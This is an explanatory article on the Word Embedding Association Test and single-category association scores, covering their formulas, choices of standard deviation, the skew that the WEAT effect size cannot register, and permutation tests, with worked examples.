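# Single-category association scores, and the one-directional bias that the WEAT effect size can hide

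## Word embeddings and the test that compares two sets of words

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a statistical test for stereotypes and other associations in word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word and is learned from the contexts in which the word appears in a large body of text. Language software often uses these vectors, so it can pick up stereotypes from them. The WEAT takes two sets of words, such as flowers and insects, and produces a single number for how differently they relate to two further sets, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. A single-category association score leaves out the insects and measures only whether flowers are closer to pleasant or unpleasant words. The two kinds of score can differ in direction, for a reason that goes back to the 1998 psychological experiment on which the WEAT was modeled.

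### Words as vectors

Embeddings rest on the observation that words with similar meanings appear near similar words. Suppose a program counts how often three words occur near "garden" and near "sting", and gets 8 and 2 for "rose", 4 and 1 for "tulip", and 2 and 8 for "wasp". Each pair of counts is a vector, which one can draw as an arrow from the corner of a graph. The arrows for "rose" and "tulip" point in the same direction, while the arrow for "wasp" points in a different one. The arrow for "rose" is twice as long as the one for "tulip" because "rose" occurs more often in this imaginary text.

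Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it depends on their directions but not their lengths. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For "rose" and "tulip" it is exactly 1, the highest possible value. For "rose" and "wasp" it is 32/68, or about 0.47. The cosine is 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

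Real embeddings are much larger. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), which introduced the WEAT, used a ready-made set of vectors called GloVe. Its makers had trained it on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text, and it holds 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million different tokens. The numbers come from counts of how often words occur together within a ten-word window. GloVe compresses these counts, which strengthens the signal. In earlier pilot work, the raw counts had given much weaker results.

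A single cosine from such a set doesn't mean much. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the first draft of the paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) conceded that these similarities have no intuitive interpretation, and they relied only on relative nearness. They wrote that if "programmer" is closer to "man" than to "woman", that suggests a gender stereotype but is far from conclusive. One problem is that many words have several meanings. "Rose" is also the past tense of "rise", and "fly" is a verb as well as an insect. So they averaged over sets of words.

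The test uses target words and attribute words. Target words are the words whose associations the researcher wants to measure, here 25 flowers (such as "aster", "tulip" and "daffodil") and 25 insects (such as "ant", "maggot" and "dragonfly"). Attribute words are the two contrasting sets against which those associations are measured, here 25 pleasant words (such as "caress", "sunrise" and "laughter") and 25 unpleasant words (such as "filth", "grief" and "vomit"). The terms "target" and "attribute" come from psychology, as do the word lists.

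### The Implicit Association Test

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, wanted to measure attitudes that people might not report or know they had. Their Implicit Association Test (IAT) infers these attitudes from how quickly people sort words. They introduced it with a thought experiment in which it is easy to say "hello" to male faces and names and "goodbye" to female ones, but hard to say "hello" to male faces and female names and "goodbye" to female faces and male names. The second task is hard because each answer covers two things that the speaker doesn't associate with each other.

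In the experiment with flowers and insects, 32 psychology students sat at a computer with one forefinger on a left-hand key and the other on a right-hand key. The procedure had five steps:

1. The students sorted flower names from insect names.
2. They sorted pleasant words from unpleasant ones.
3. The two tasks alternated on the same two keys. A student might press left for a flower or a pleasant word, and right for an insect or an unpleasant word.
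4. The students practised flowers and insects again with the keys swapped.
5. The two tasks alternated once more under the swapped arrangement, so that insects now shared a key with pleasant words.

Half the students met the two combined tasks in the opposite order.

The students were on average 167 milliseconds slower when insects shared a key with pleasant words. Greenwald and his co-authors converted the response times to logarithms and calculated each student's difference between the two combined tasks. They divided the average difference by its standard deviation across students, which gave an effect size of 1.35. By convention, an effect size of 0.8 is considered large.

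This number measures a preference for flowers over insects. Greenwald and colleagues stated explicitly that the IAT measures people's "relative implicit attitudes" towards the two categories. The design can't measure attitudes to either category separately, because whenever flowers share a key with pleasant words, insects have to share the other key with unpleasant words. A student who loves flowers and has no feelings about insects will find that arrangement easy, and so will a student who is indifferent to flowers and hates insects. Greenwald and colleagues also described a variant of their thought experiment with Black and White faces and with pleasant and unpleasant words. They remarked in a footnote that the pairing they labelled "Black + pleasant" could equally be called "White + unpleasant", since both names refer to the same arrangement of answers and the same set of response times.

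The same students also rated each category on a drawing of a thermometer that ran from 0 (cold) to 99 (warm), with 50 as neutral. On average they rated flowers 51 degrees above insects. A student could produce that gap by marking flowers at 99 and insects at 48, or flowers at 51 and insects at 0. A researcher can check the two marks to see which it was, but the IAT doesn't produce a separate score for each category.

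### Dropping one of the two categories

This hardly matters for flowers and insects, but it does for many other questions. A psychologist who studies self-esteem wants to know how people feel about themselves, but an IAT requires an "other" as a contrast, so the score depends partly on how people feel about the other. *Single category and comparative measures of implicit social cognition* (2006), a conference abstract, states that the IAT measures the relative strengths of pairs of associations and cannot give the absolute strength of the associations with one concept.

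Karpinski and Steinman (2006), in *The single category implicit association test*, responded with a version that has only one target category. Epifania, Anselmi and Robusto (2025), in *Comparing the ability of the IAT and of the SC-IAT*, illustrate the change with soft drinks. In an ordinary IAT, Coke shares a key with good words while Pepsi shares the other key with bad words, and then the two brands change places. The single-category version leaves out Pepsi. Coke first shares a key with good words while bad words have the other key to themselves, and then Coke moves to the key for bad words. A software script that Draine based on Karpinski and Steinman's task gives each arrangement 24 practice trials and 72 scored trials. The score is the difference in average response time between the two arrangements, divided by a standard deviation of the response times. Its sign shows whether the person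 sorts Coke more easily with good words or with bad words.

Karpinski and Steinman ran four studies. In the first three, on soda brands, self-esteem and racial attitudes, they found that the task was internally consistent (its parts agreed with one another) and contributed uniquely to the understanding of implicit attitudes. The fourth examined whether people could fake their scores. After removing participants with high error rates, the researchers found no significant effect of self-presentation. However, this step may have excluded people who were faking, since making deliberate mistakes is one obvious way to fake a sorting task.

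In a much larger study, *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023) randomly assigned over 100,000 volunteers to different tasks and topics. On race, those who took the ordinary IAT had an average score of 0.35, which indicates a preference for White over Black people. Those who took the single-category version, with Black people as the only target, averaged −0.14, which means that they associated Black people more with good than with bad. Similar reversals appeared for old people, gay people, fat people and several other groups. Both results can be true because people can associate Black people with good words on balance and still associate White people with good words more strongly. However, Axt, Buttrick and Feng warn that the zero point of a single-category task is harder to interpret than that of a comparison, so the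 negative score is weaker evidence of goodwill than it seems.

It is also not settled which version better predicts what people do or believe. Axt and colleagues tested both on 250 self-reported outcomes, such as support for policies and past contact with the group. The single-category task reliably predicted 76 per cent of them and the ordinary IAT 60 per cent. But Epifania and colleagues re-analysed an experiment on dark and milk chocolate and found that the ordinary IAT predicted behaviour better. This may be partly because choosing between two chocolates is itself a comparison.

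### The WEAT

Caliskan and colleagues adapted the two-category IAT to word vectors. They kept its four sets of words but replaced reaction time with cosine similarity, so the vectors for two things that a person sorts together quickly should have a high cosine.

The calculation starts with one target word. Call it w, and call the two attribute sets A (pleasant words) and B (unpleasant words). The association difference of w is

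s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The association difference for "rose" is its average cosine with the 25 pleasant words minus its average cosine with the 25 unpleasant words. If those averages were 0.30 and 0.18 (invented figures), the difference would be +0.12. A positive value means that the word is closer to the pleasant set, a negative value means that it is closer to the unpleasant set, and zero means that it is equally close to both.

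Up to this point nothing has compared flowers with insects. That happens in the next step. Call the flowers X and the insects Y. The WEAT effect size is

d = (mean of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − mean of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y together

The part in brackets is the average association difference of the 25 flowers minus that of the 25 insects. The divisor is the standard deviation of all 50 association differences. Dividing by it expresses a small gap between cosines in standard deviations, which makes it comparable across word lists and embeddings.

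For flowers and insects, the effect size in GloVe was 1.50. This number has a different meaning from the 1.35 found for the students, as both versions of the paper point out. The standard deviation in the IAT measures how much people differ from one another, whereas in the WEAT it measures how much words differ, because an embedding blends many people's writing into one set of vectors. The WEAT effect size also has a maximum, which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues put at 2.0. It would reach that maximum if every flower had the same association difference and every insect had another, because the standard deviation of the pooled values would then be half the gap between the two groups, and the gap divided by half of itself is 2. Any variation among the flowers or among the insects increases the standard deviation and lowers the effect size. An effect size of 1.50 therefore means that the two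 groups of words are well separated on the scale from unpleasant to pleasant.

The WEAT effect size does not show where either set of words lies on the scale from unpleasant to pleasant. It compares each word's association with pleasant and unpleasant terms, and then compares the results for flowers and insects. A verbal summary can easily omit one of these comparisons. When Caliskan and colleagues describe the 1998 finding on race, they write that European American names were "significantly more easily associated with pleasant than unpleasant terms", and then add that this is in comparison with African American names. Without the addition, the sentence would be a claim about European American names on their own, which neither the IAT nor the WEAT effect size can support.

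Suppose, using made-up figures, that the flowers' average association difference exceeds the insects' by 0.15. Flowers might average +0.10 and insects −0.05, which puts flowers on the pleasant side and insects on the unpleasant side, as most people would picture. Flowers might also average +0.20 and insects +0.05, so that both are closer to the pleasant words. Or flowers might average −0.05 and insects −0.20, so that both are closer to the unpleasant words, though flowers less so. In all three cases X is closer to A than Y is, after allowing for how close each is to B, but X is closer to A than to B only in the first two.

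## How the single-category score is calculated, and what the WEAT effect size leaves out

To find out which attribute set flowers or insects are closer to, we have to look at each target set's association difference before subtracting one from the other. A single-category score takes the association difference of one target word, or the average for one target set, and divides it by a standard deviation. This divisor differs from the WEAT's, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting the score.

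### The score for one word

Caliskan and colleagues introduced the score alongside the WEAT in 2017. For a target word w and attribute sets A and B it is

single-category score = s(w, A, B) ÷ standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B together

The numerator is the same association difference that the WEAT uses. The divisor measures how much the cosine similarity between w and the attribute words varies across those words. Confusingly, the 2017 paper uses the same symbol, s(w, A, B), for both the undivided difference in its WEAT formulas and the final single-category score.

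In an invented example, a word has cosines of 0.30, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.24 with four pleasant words, and of 0.22, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.18 with four unpleasant ones. The averages are 0.27 and 0.21, so the association difference is +0.06. All eight cosines average 0.24, and their squared distances from that average add up to 0.0112. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.0112 ÷ 8, or 0.0374. Dividing the association difference by the standard deviation gives a score of 1.60.

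The positive sign means that the word is closer to the pleasant set. The size of the score is harder to interpret. Another word has cosines of 0.23, 0.23, 0.24 and 0.22 with the pleasant words and 0.20, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.19 with the unpleasant ones. Its association difference is only 0.03, but its score is 1.81 because its cosines hardly vary within each attribute set. The score therefore depends on the spread within each set as well as the difference between their means, so it can rank words differently than the association difference does.

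### WEFAT, SC-WEAT and SC-EAT

Caliskan and colleagues presented the score as one step in their Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), not as a bias test in its own right. They designed WEFAT to find out whether word vectors carry facts about the world. Each target word has a number from outside the embedding, such as the percentage of workers in an occupation who are women, and a linear regression predicts this number from the word's score. Strictly, WEFAT is the score plus the regression, though many people use the name for the score alone.

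The same formula came to be called Single-Category WEAT, or SC-WEAT. According to *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024), the score first appeared as part of WEFAT, and Caliskan and co-authors clarified it in a 2022 study of gender in English text. *ML-EAT* uses the name SC-EAT, without the W, because researchers now apply such tests to images and speech as well as words. Chan calls it the "normalized association score" in *Speedy Word Embedding Association Test and Extras Using R*, and *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) extends it to video as SC-VEAT.

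Researchers often choose the single-category score because they have no second target set. *Debias-CLR* (2024), a study of bias in healthcare models, had only one class of targets, clinical phenotypes, which were the same for every group of patients. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compares one piece of text with two sets of face images in CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same vector space. The researchers could have used pairs of opposite traits as targets, but they had no confirmation that words with opposite meanings are also opposites in CLIP's space.

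The sign convention varies between papers, so it needs checking in each one. With the 2017 formula, a positive score means the category is closer to A, the first attribute set. *Debias-CLR* uses the opposite convention, so a positive score means the category is closer to the second attribute.

### Which standard deviation

The 2017 formulas contain only the abbreviation "std-dev", which leaves at least three possibilities. The total population standard deviation, used above, takes the distance of all eight cosines from their common average and divides the sum of squares by eight. The total sample standard deviation divides it by seven instead. The within-group standard deviation measures each cosine's distance from the average of its own attribute set, so the gap between the sets doesn't contribute to it. For the word with an association difference of 0.06, the results are:

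| Standard deviation | Value | Score | Highest possible score with 4 + 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, population | 0.0374 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Total, sample | 0.0400 | 1.50 | 1.87 |
| Within-group | 0.0258 | 2.32 | none |

The ceiling of 2 follows from a short calculation. Let D be the gap between the average cosine with A and the average cosine with B, and let W be the average squared distance of the cosines from the mean of their own set. If A and B are the same size, the overall mean lies halfway between the two set means, at a distance of D/2 from each. The total variance is then W + D²/4, and

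score = D ÷ √(W + D²/4)

In the example, W is 0.0005 and D²/4 is 0.0009. Their sum is 0.0014, which has a square root of 0.0374. If D is positive and W is zero, the square root is D/2 and the score is 2. Any variation within the sets makes the divisor larger and the score smaller, so 2 is the maximum. If D is negative, the minimum is −2 for the same reason.

With the sample standard deviation, the score shrinks by a factor of √((N − 1)/N), where N is the total number of attribute words, so the maximum is 1.87 for eight words and 1.98 for fifty. The within-group version has no maximum because its divisor contains only W, which approaches zero as the cosines within each set become more alike. Unequal sets can also push the score above 2. With eight words in A and 24 in B, the population version can reach 2.31.

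The WEAT effect size can be calculated with the same three versions of the standard deviation, taken over target words instead of attribute words, and software packages differ in which they use. WEFE, a Python library, uses the total population standard deviation. An R package documented as *WEFAT via simple item bootstrap* uses the total sample version for both the WEAT and the single-category score. *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and Single-Category WEAT*, the manual page of another R package, PsychWordVec, recommends the total sample version for the WEAT. It also offers the within-group version, but warns that this may overestimate the effect when there are only a few target words with small variances.

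The original paper probably used the sample standard deviation too. The PsychWordVec manual includes a rerun of the 2017 test of mathematics and arts words on the GloVe vectors. With the total sample standard deviation, the effect size is 1.055, close to the 1.06 that Caliskan and colleagues published. The population version would have given 1.09.

The choice of standard deviation also affects how to judge a result. Wolfe and colleagues and Chan both treat the effect size as Cohen's d, for which 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large. But Cohen's d for two groups normally uses the within-group standard deviation. For long word lists, a score of 0.2 calculated with the total standard deviation corresponds to 0.20 with the within-group one, and 0.8 corresponds to 0.87, so the conventional thresholds still roughly apply. The difference is greater for higher scores,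 and 1.5 corresponds to about 2.27.

### From one word to a set

A single word may be ambiguous or rare, so researchers usually want a score for a whole target set. Wolfe and colleagues supply one as Level 2 of their Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT). Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT, and Level 3 lists the average cosines between each target set and each attribute set. Level 2 starts by averaging over the target set T, separately for each attribute word x:

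u(T, x) = mean of cos(t, x) over all t in T

The set-level single-category score is then

(mean of u(T, a) over all a in A − mean of u(T, b) over all b in B) ÷ standard deviation of u(T, x) over all x in A and B together

If T contains only one word w, u(T, x) equals cos(w, x), and the formula reduces to the 2017 score.

When T contains several words, the numerator is the average of their association differences, but the score is not the average of their individual scores. For example, a second target word added to the one in the first example could have cosines of 0.24, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.30 with the same pleasant words and 0.18, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.22 with the same unpleasant ones. Its association difference is also 0.06 and its score is also 1.60. But the two words' high and low cosines fall on different attribute words, so averaging evens them out. The averaged cosines are 0.27 with every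 pleasant word and 0.20, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.20 with the unpleasant ones. Their standard deviation is 0.0308, so the set scores 1.95, even though the average association difference is still 0.06. A set-level score is therefore not directly comparable with a single word's score, and it tends to be higher for long target lists.

### Why two scores do not subtract to the WEAT effect size

The numerator of the WEAT effect size equals the numerator of X's score minus the numerator of Y's score. The effect size itself is not the difference between the two scores, because the divisors differ. The WEAT divides by the spread of association differences across target words. The set-level score for X divides by the spread of X's average cosines across attribute words, and the score for Y divides by the corresponding spread for Y.

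In one of the original WEAT tests, which uses pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, Wolfe and colleagues report set-level scores of 1.09 for young people's names and 0.94 for old people's names. These scores differ by only 0.15, but the WEAT effect size is 1.21.

The two divisors also measure different kinds of variation. The WEAT effect size is large when the words within each target set have similar association differences. A single-category score is large when the words within each attribute set have similar cosines with the target. A set of names could be closer to "sunrise" and "laughter" than to "filth" by wide but very unequal margins, and its single-category score would be modest. Comparing the size of a WEAT effect with the size of a single-category score is therefore not very informative, but the undivided association differences can be compared.

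### A constant that the WEAT effect size cannot register

Suppose every target word in X and Y moves towards A by the same amount, c, so that each association difference s(w, A, B) becomes s(w, A, B) + c.

The averages for X and Y both rise by c, so c cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the numerator of the WEAT effect size stays the same. The average of all target words also rises by c, so each word is as far from it as before. The standard deviation depends only on those distances, so it stays the same too. The effect size is therefore unchanged, whichever of the three standard deviations one uses. The same cancellation happens in the permutation test, so the p-value doesn't change either.

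Suppose the two words in X have association differences of 0.09 and 0.11, and the two in Y have 0.01 and 0.03. All four words lean towards A. The averages are 0.10 and 0.02, and the population standard deviation of all four values is 0.0412, so the WEAT effect size is 0.08 ÷ 0.0412, or about 1.94. If we subtract 0.06 from each value, the effect size is still about 1.94, but X now has 0.03 and 0.05 and Y has −0.05 and −0.03, so the two sets lean in opposite directions.

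The WEAT effect size can hide a bias altogether. If the two words in X score 0.28 and 0.32 and the two in Y score 0.29 and 0.31, both sets average 0.30 and the effect size is zero, even though all four words lean towards A more strongly than any word in the previous example.

*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) names the two patterns, following earlier work by de Vassimon Manela and others. A "stereotype" is a difference between words, as when some occupations lean male and others female. A "skew" is an average lean of all the words towards the same attribute. The paper proves that the WEAT effect size is not sensitive to skew, which the cancellation of c also shows. Its proof that the effect size is sensitive to stereotypes assumes that the researcher has sorted the words correctly, so that every word in X lies on the same side of every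 word in Y. A stereotype that divides the words within X and within Y, instead of separating X from Y, can cancel out just as a skew does.

The WEAT effect size can reach its maximum of 2 even when both word sets lean toward the same attribute set. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, remark that the effect size reaches its extremes only if all words in X have the same association difference and all words in Y have exactly its negative. But their proof requires only that the words within each set have the same association difference, so the effect size would also be 2 if that difference were 0.10 for every word in X and 0.02 for every word in Y.

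### Swapping targets and attributes

Nothing in an embedding marks a word as a target or an attribute. In one test, Caliskan and colleagues used male and female names as targets and career and family words as attributes. In another, they used mathematics and arts words as targets and male and female terms as attributes. Swapping the targets and attributes doesn't change the numerator of the WEAT effect size, but it does change the single-category scores.

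The reason is easiest to see in a table of the four average cosines between sets. These invented ones match the example in which X averages 0.10 and Y averages 0.02:

| | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Y | 0.12 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| X minus Y | +0.08 | 0.00 | +0.08 |

The right-hand column holds the numerators of the set-level scores for X and Y. Both are positive, so both target sets lean towards A. The bottom row holds the numerators after the swap, when A and B are the targets. Here A leans towards X, and B leans towards neither X nor Y. The bottom right-hand figure is the WEAT numerator, which is 0.08 whether one subtracts down the column or along the row.

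Statisticians call such a difference of differences an interaction. It is unaffected by anything that raises a whole row or column of the table, such as a general closeness of all targets to A. Swapping the targets and attributes can still change the WEAT effect size, because its divisor then measures the spread across the former attribute words.

The claim that both sets lean the same way is about one direction of the table. Whether nurses are closer to women than to men is a different question from whether women are closer to nurses than to engineers, and a single-category score measures only one of these, depending on which words are the targets. A researcher has to decide which question matters before calculating the score.

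### Bias or offset

The WEAT discards the shared lean, and the single-category score keeps it. Whether that is an advantage depends on what the lean is.

On one view, a lean that both sets of words share is part of the bias. Wolfe and colleagues point out that most people would take the WEAT result for young and old names to mean that old names are unpleasant, when both sets are closer to the pleasant words. That is a serious mistake for a social scientist who wants to describe attitudes to old people. The shared lean also matters in practice, because some software uses cosine similarity directly, for example to group similar documents. Schröder and colleagues argued in 2021 that it makes sense to measure bias with cosines for such uses. If occupation words are all closer to "he" than to "she", that lean will be present in the similarities the software uses, whatever its origin.

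On the other view the shared lean is an offset that almost any word would show, and the WEAT is right to cancel it. The mathematics makes this plausible. In their 2024 paper Schröder and colleagues rewrite the association difference as a single product. Scale every vector to length 1, and let â be the average of the vectors in A and b̂ the average of those in B. Then

s(w, A, B) = w · (â − b̂)

where the dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Now suppose that all target vectors have a part m in common, so that w = m + r, where r is particular to the word. The association difference splits into m · (â − b̂), which is the same for every word, and r · (â − b̂), which is not. The first term is the constant c again. It can be sizeable, since in some models nearly all vectors point in a similar direction, a condition known as anisotropy. In that case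 a positive single-category score may reveal more about the general shape of the embedding than about flowers or old people.

The attribute words can also produce an offset. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) define a word as unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" if the co-occurrence measure from which the embedding learns is the same for the word paired with "man" as for the word paired with "woman". Under idealised conditions, including an embedding that reproduces these measures without error, the word's vector then has the same inner product with both attribute vectors. But a cosine is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two vectors, and the length of a word's vector depends on the word's frequency. Ethayarajh et al. conclude that an unbiased word has equal cosines with the two attribute words only if those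 words are equally frequent.

Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 5 and an inner product of 6 with each of two attribute words, whose vectors have lengths 4 and 5. Its cosines with them are 0.30 and 0.24, so the association difference is +0.06, even though the word has no bias by this definition. The single-category score includes all of this offset. The WEAT can also include some of it, because the offset varies between words. Another neutral word of length 5, with an inner product of 3 with each attribute word, has cosines of 0.15 and 0.12, a difference of only +0.03. If these two words are the targets, subtracting one difference from the other cancels only part of the offset.

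How much this matters depends on the attributes. Ethayarajh and his co-authors note that gender words usually come in pairs of roughly equal frequency, such as "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl". Nothing guarantees this for pleasant and unpleasant words, so a zero point on a gender scale is somewhat more believable than one on a pleasantness scale. Schröder and colleagues (2021) object that it is unclear how much the information in vector length affects fairness in actual applications. This is a fair point for applications that use cosines anyway, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about the people who wrote the text.

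#### What control words could settle

One remedy is to calculate the average association difference with the same A and B for a set of control words. These words should have no connection with the attributes and should preferably be about as frequent as the targets. In the earlier example, X is at +0.10 and Y is at +0.02. If the control words average zero, both target sets lean further towards A than ordinary words do. If the control words average +0.02, only X does. If they average +0.06, X is 0.04 above the ordinary level and Y is 0.04 below it, which is the two-directional pattern that a reader of the WEAT result would have assumed.

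Ethayarajh and colleagues used something close to such a control set. They drew 200 words at random from those that occur at least 10,000 times in Wikipedia, leaving out words already on their lists of gender-specific and gender-stereotyped words. They measured gender association with their own score, which multiplies a word's vector by a "gender direction" without dividing by the vector's length. The random words averaged 0.119 in absolute value, against 0.450 for 68 stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "architect". That difference is encouraging, but an average of absolute values cannot reveal an offset, because +0.1 and −0.1 count the same. Detecting an offset would require the average of the signed scores. It is also hard to find neutral words by random selection. The list included "hormonal", which scored −0.551, on the female side, a stronger association than the average for the stereotyped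 words.

If the control words themselves lean towards men, the cause may be the geometry of the embedding, or the text may actually mention men more often in every context. In the second case, subtracting the controls would remove a real bias. Subtracting them is therefore right for testing whether occupations are more male than other words, but not for testing whether the language as a whole leans male.

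Agreement with human ratings, which researchers often offer as validation, doesn't show that the zero point is correct either. The Sora study took ten categories of images that people had rated for pleasantness, generated 30 videos for each, and found a correlation of 0.91 between the ratings and the single-category scores. The study presents this as evidence that the direction of the scores matches human judgement. However, adding a constant to every score would leave the correlation unchanged, so it supports the order of the ten categories but doesn't show whether a category with a score of +0.3 is really on the pleasant side. For occupations, census figures allow a more direct check because they have a natural midpoint at 50 per cent women.

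### The comparison that remains

The single-category score drops the WEAT's second target set but still compares A with B. An association difference of +0.06 can come from cosines of 0.30 and 0.24, from 0.06 and 0.00, or from −0.01 and −0.07. In the last case, the word has a slightly negative similarity to both sets, but less so to A. The score also can't distinguish a word strongly linked to both men and women from a word that has little to do with either, if each word's two cosines are equal.

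This is why Level 3 of the ML-EAT reports the average cosines themselves. The same cosine can mean different things in different embeddings, but the averages show whether a large score comes from a gap of 0.10 or 0.01.

### Which scores can be compared

Researchers often want to know whether one embedding is more biased than another, or whether an attempt to remove bias has worked. Schröder and colleagues (2024) set out two requirements for scores used in these comparisons. A score is "trustworthy" if it indicates no bias only when every target word is equally close to the attribute sets. It is "comparable" if its highest and lowest possible values don't depend on the attribute vectors.

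They prove that a word's undivided association difference is trustworthy, because it is zero exactly when the two average cosines are equal, but not comparable, because it ranges from minus to plus the length of â − b̂, which varies between models. With 25 pairs of gender words, they found lengths from 0.198 to 5.206 in ten language models. The 5.206 must be a mistake or come from a different calculation, since the difference between two averages of vectors of length 1 cannot be longer than 2. But several of the other lengths differ by a factor of four or five, so the score is still not comparable between models.

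For target sets of equal size, the WEAT effect size always has a range of −2 to 2, but it can be zero even when every word is biased. It also depends heavily on the variation within each target set. When Schröder and colleagues compared two selections of stereotypically male and female job titles in the language model DistilBERT, the selection with the clearer separation between the two groups had the lower effect size.

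An earlier example in the 2021 draft is harder to accept. In the model BERT, "footballer" and "bishop" against "hairdresser" and "sociologist" gave an effect size of 1.73. Schröder and colleagues then replaced "bishop" with "lawmaker" and "sociologist" with "nurse", which they describe as more strongly stereotyped, and report that the effect size fell almost exactly to zero. If that description is right, the effect size could not have fallen that far, because it cannot be lower than 1 when both words in X score higher than both words in Y, whichever total standard deviation is used.

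The same two requirements apply to the single-category scores. The score for one word is trustworthy because it is zero only if the association difference is zero, though it is undefined (zero divided by zero) if all the cosines are identical. The set-level score is not trustworthy, because an association difference of +0.05 for one target word and −0.05 for another cancel. It therefore registers a skew across the set but can miss a stereotype within it, which is the reverse of the WEAT effect size.

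Both single-category scores range from −2 to 2 when the attribute sets are of equal size and the population standard deviation is used. A suitable vector can reach these limits as long as no attribute vector is a linear combination of the others, which is usually true with 50 attribute words and 300 dimensions. This shared range satisfies the definition of comparability, but it is a weak guarantee. Two embeddings can still produce different scores for the same association difference because the attribute words are more scattered in one than in the other.

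Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that if X and Y contain one word each, the WEAT effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference in association, because neither set has any internal variation. They use this to show how easily one can contrive a result. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "woman" and "man", with an effect size of 2 in both cases.

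The single-category score has the same flaw, but it depends on the number of attribute words instead of target words. The score works with one target word, but with one attribute word on each side it is always 2 or −2 (or about 1.41 in size with the sample standard deviation). Like the WEAT effect size, it is also sensitive to the choice of attribute words. In the example of the door and the curtain, the difference between the two words, before dividing by the standard deviation, was 0.021 in the male direction with one pair of attributes and 0.071 in the female direction with the other. Changing the words for male and female must therefore have shifted the association of at least one of the two target words by 0.046 or more.

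In their 2021 draft, Schröder and colleagues divide the association difference by the length of â − b̂ instead of a standard deviation, which turns it into the cosine between the word and the direction from B to A. The result lies between −1 and 1, and the scatter of the attribute words around their averages affects it only through that direction. Because the divisor is the same for every word, the result preserves the order of the association differences. For a set of words, they measure skew by the average score and stereotype by the standard deviation of the scores, which separates two things that the WEAT and the single-category score each capture only in part. A part common to all target vectors still raises the average, as it raises the single-category score, so a researcher would still need control words to detect this offset.

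## Testing whether a single-category score could be chance

In the worked example, a word scored 1.60 out of a possible 2 with only four pleasant and four unpleasant words. With lists this short, the gap between the word's associations with the two lists could be due to which words happened to be chosen. The usual check is a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels and counts how often the shuffled groups produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Researchers use permutation tests for both the WEAT and the single-category score, but they shuffle different words in each, so the two p-values mean different things.

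### Which words the test shuffles

For the WEAT, the researcher first computes the association difference of every target word. The researcher then pools the words in X and Y, divides the pool into two new sets of the original size, and subtracts the second set's total association difference from the first set's. The p-value is the share of all possible divisions that give a result at least as large as the result for the original X and Y.

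In an earlier example, the association differences were 0.09 and 0.11 in X and 0.01 and 0.03 in Y. There are six ways to choose two of the four words as X, and only the real choice gives a gap between the means as large as 0.08. The p-value is therefore 1/6, or .17, which is the lowest possible with four target words, even though the effect size is 1.94.

Caliskan and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the two target sets don't differ in their relative similarity to the two attribute sets. If that is true, the labels "flower" and "insect" are interchangeable, and shuffling them should often produce a gap like the real one.

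The single-category test leaves the target alone and shuffles the attribute words:

1. Calculate the target's cosine with every attribute word. For a target set, average over the target words first, so that each attribute word has one value.
2. Subtract the mean for B from the mean for A.
3. Pool the values and divide them into two new groups of the same sizes as A and B.
4. Subtract the means again.
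5. Repeat this for every possible division, and count the share that gives a difference at least as large as the real one.

Here the null hypothesis is that the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" make no difference to the target's cosines. The test does not use the other target set, so it can detect a bias that both sets share and that cancels out in the WEAT.

The choice of standard deviation changes the score but not the p-value. The total standard deviation is the same for every division because the pooled values are the same. The within-group standard deviation varies, but it gets smaller as the gap between the group means gets larger, so the divisions rank in the same order with either one.

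The 2017 paper is inconsistent about what to shuffle. Its prose describes "a random permutation of the attribute words", but its formula runs over all divisions of the target words, X and Y. Later work, including the Level 1 test of Wolfe and colleagues, follows the formula. Shuffling the attributes in a WEAT would also be legitimate, but it would test whether the two attribute sets differ in their relative closeness to X and Y. It would still involve both target sets, so it would not be a single-category test.

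The 2017 paper gives no p-value for single words. The p-value from its WEFAT regression on an outside fact applies to the whole list of target words, and it could be tiny even if no single occupation had a score distinguishable from zero. Wolfe and colleagues' Level 2 test also works for a target set of one word, so it can provide the missing p-value.

### The worked example, tested

The word's cosines were 0.30, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.24 with the pleasant words and 0.22, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.18 with the unpleasant ones. There are 70 ways to choose four of these eight values as the pleasant set, A. The largest possible difference in means is 0.06, which occurs when A contains 0.30, 0.28, 0.26 and either of the two 0.24s. Two divisions therefore produce it, the real one and the one that swaps the 0.24s, so the one-tailed p-value is 2/70, or .029. The two mirror-image divisions give −0.06, so the two-tailed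 p-value is 4/70, or .057. Only the one-tailed result is significant at the conventional .05 threshold.

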